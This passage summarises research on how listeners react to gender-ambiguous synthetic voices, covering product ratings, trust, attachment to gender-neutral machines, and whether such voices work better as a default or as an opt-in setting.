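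*Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that people dislike ambiguous voices. In five experiments with 3,684 adults, people rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The ambiguous voices made listeners uneasy, which lowered their opinion of the product. A shop would have good reason to avoid such a voice, even if its customers said they approved of the idea of using one.

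This is consistent with the finding that people trusted an ambiguous voice about as much as a gendered one. Someone can trust an assistant to book the right flight and still find its voice slightly uncomfortable. The trust experiment was also much smaller, so it could have missed a modest difference.

People may also become less attached to gender-neutral machines. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) describes a study that found this when it asked people about a self-driving car called Miuu. A company that wants loyal customers will see this as a drawback, but it could be an advantage to someone who worries that lonely users are growing too fond of their assistants.

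Mohsenin and Munz think unfamiliarity best explains the unease, and they expect it to fade as people hear more ambiguous voices. If they are right, offering such a voice deep in a settings menu won't reduce the unease much, because the few people who choose it probably already like it. Most listeners would get used to an ambiguous voice only if a large company made it the default or assigned it at random, and some customers would be uncomfortable at first.
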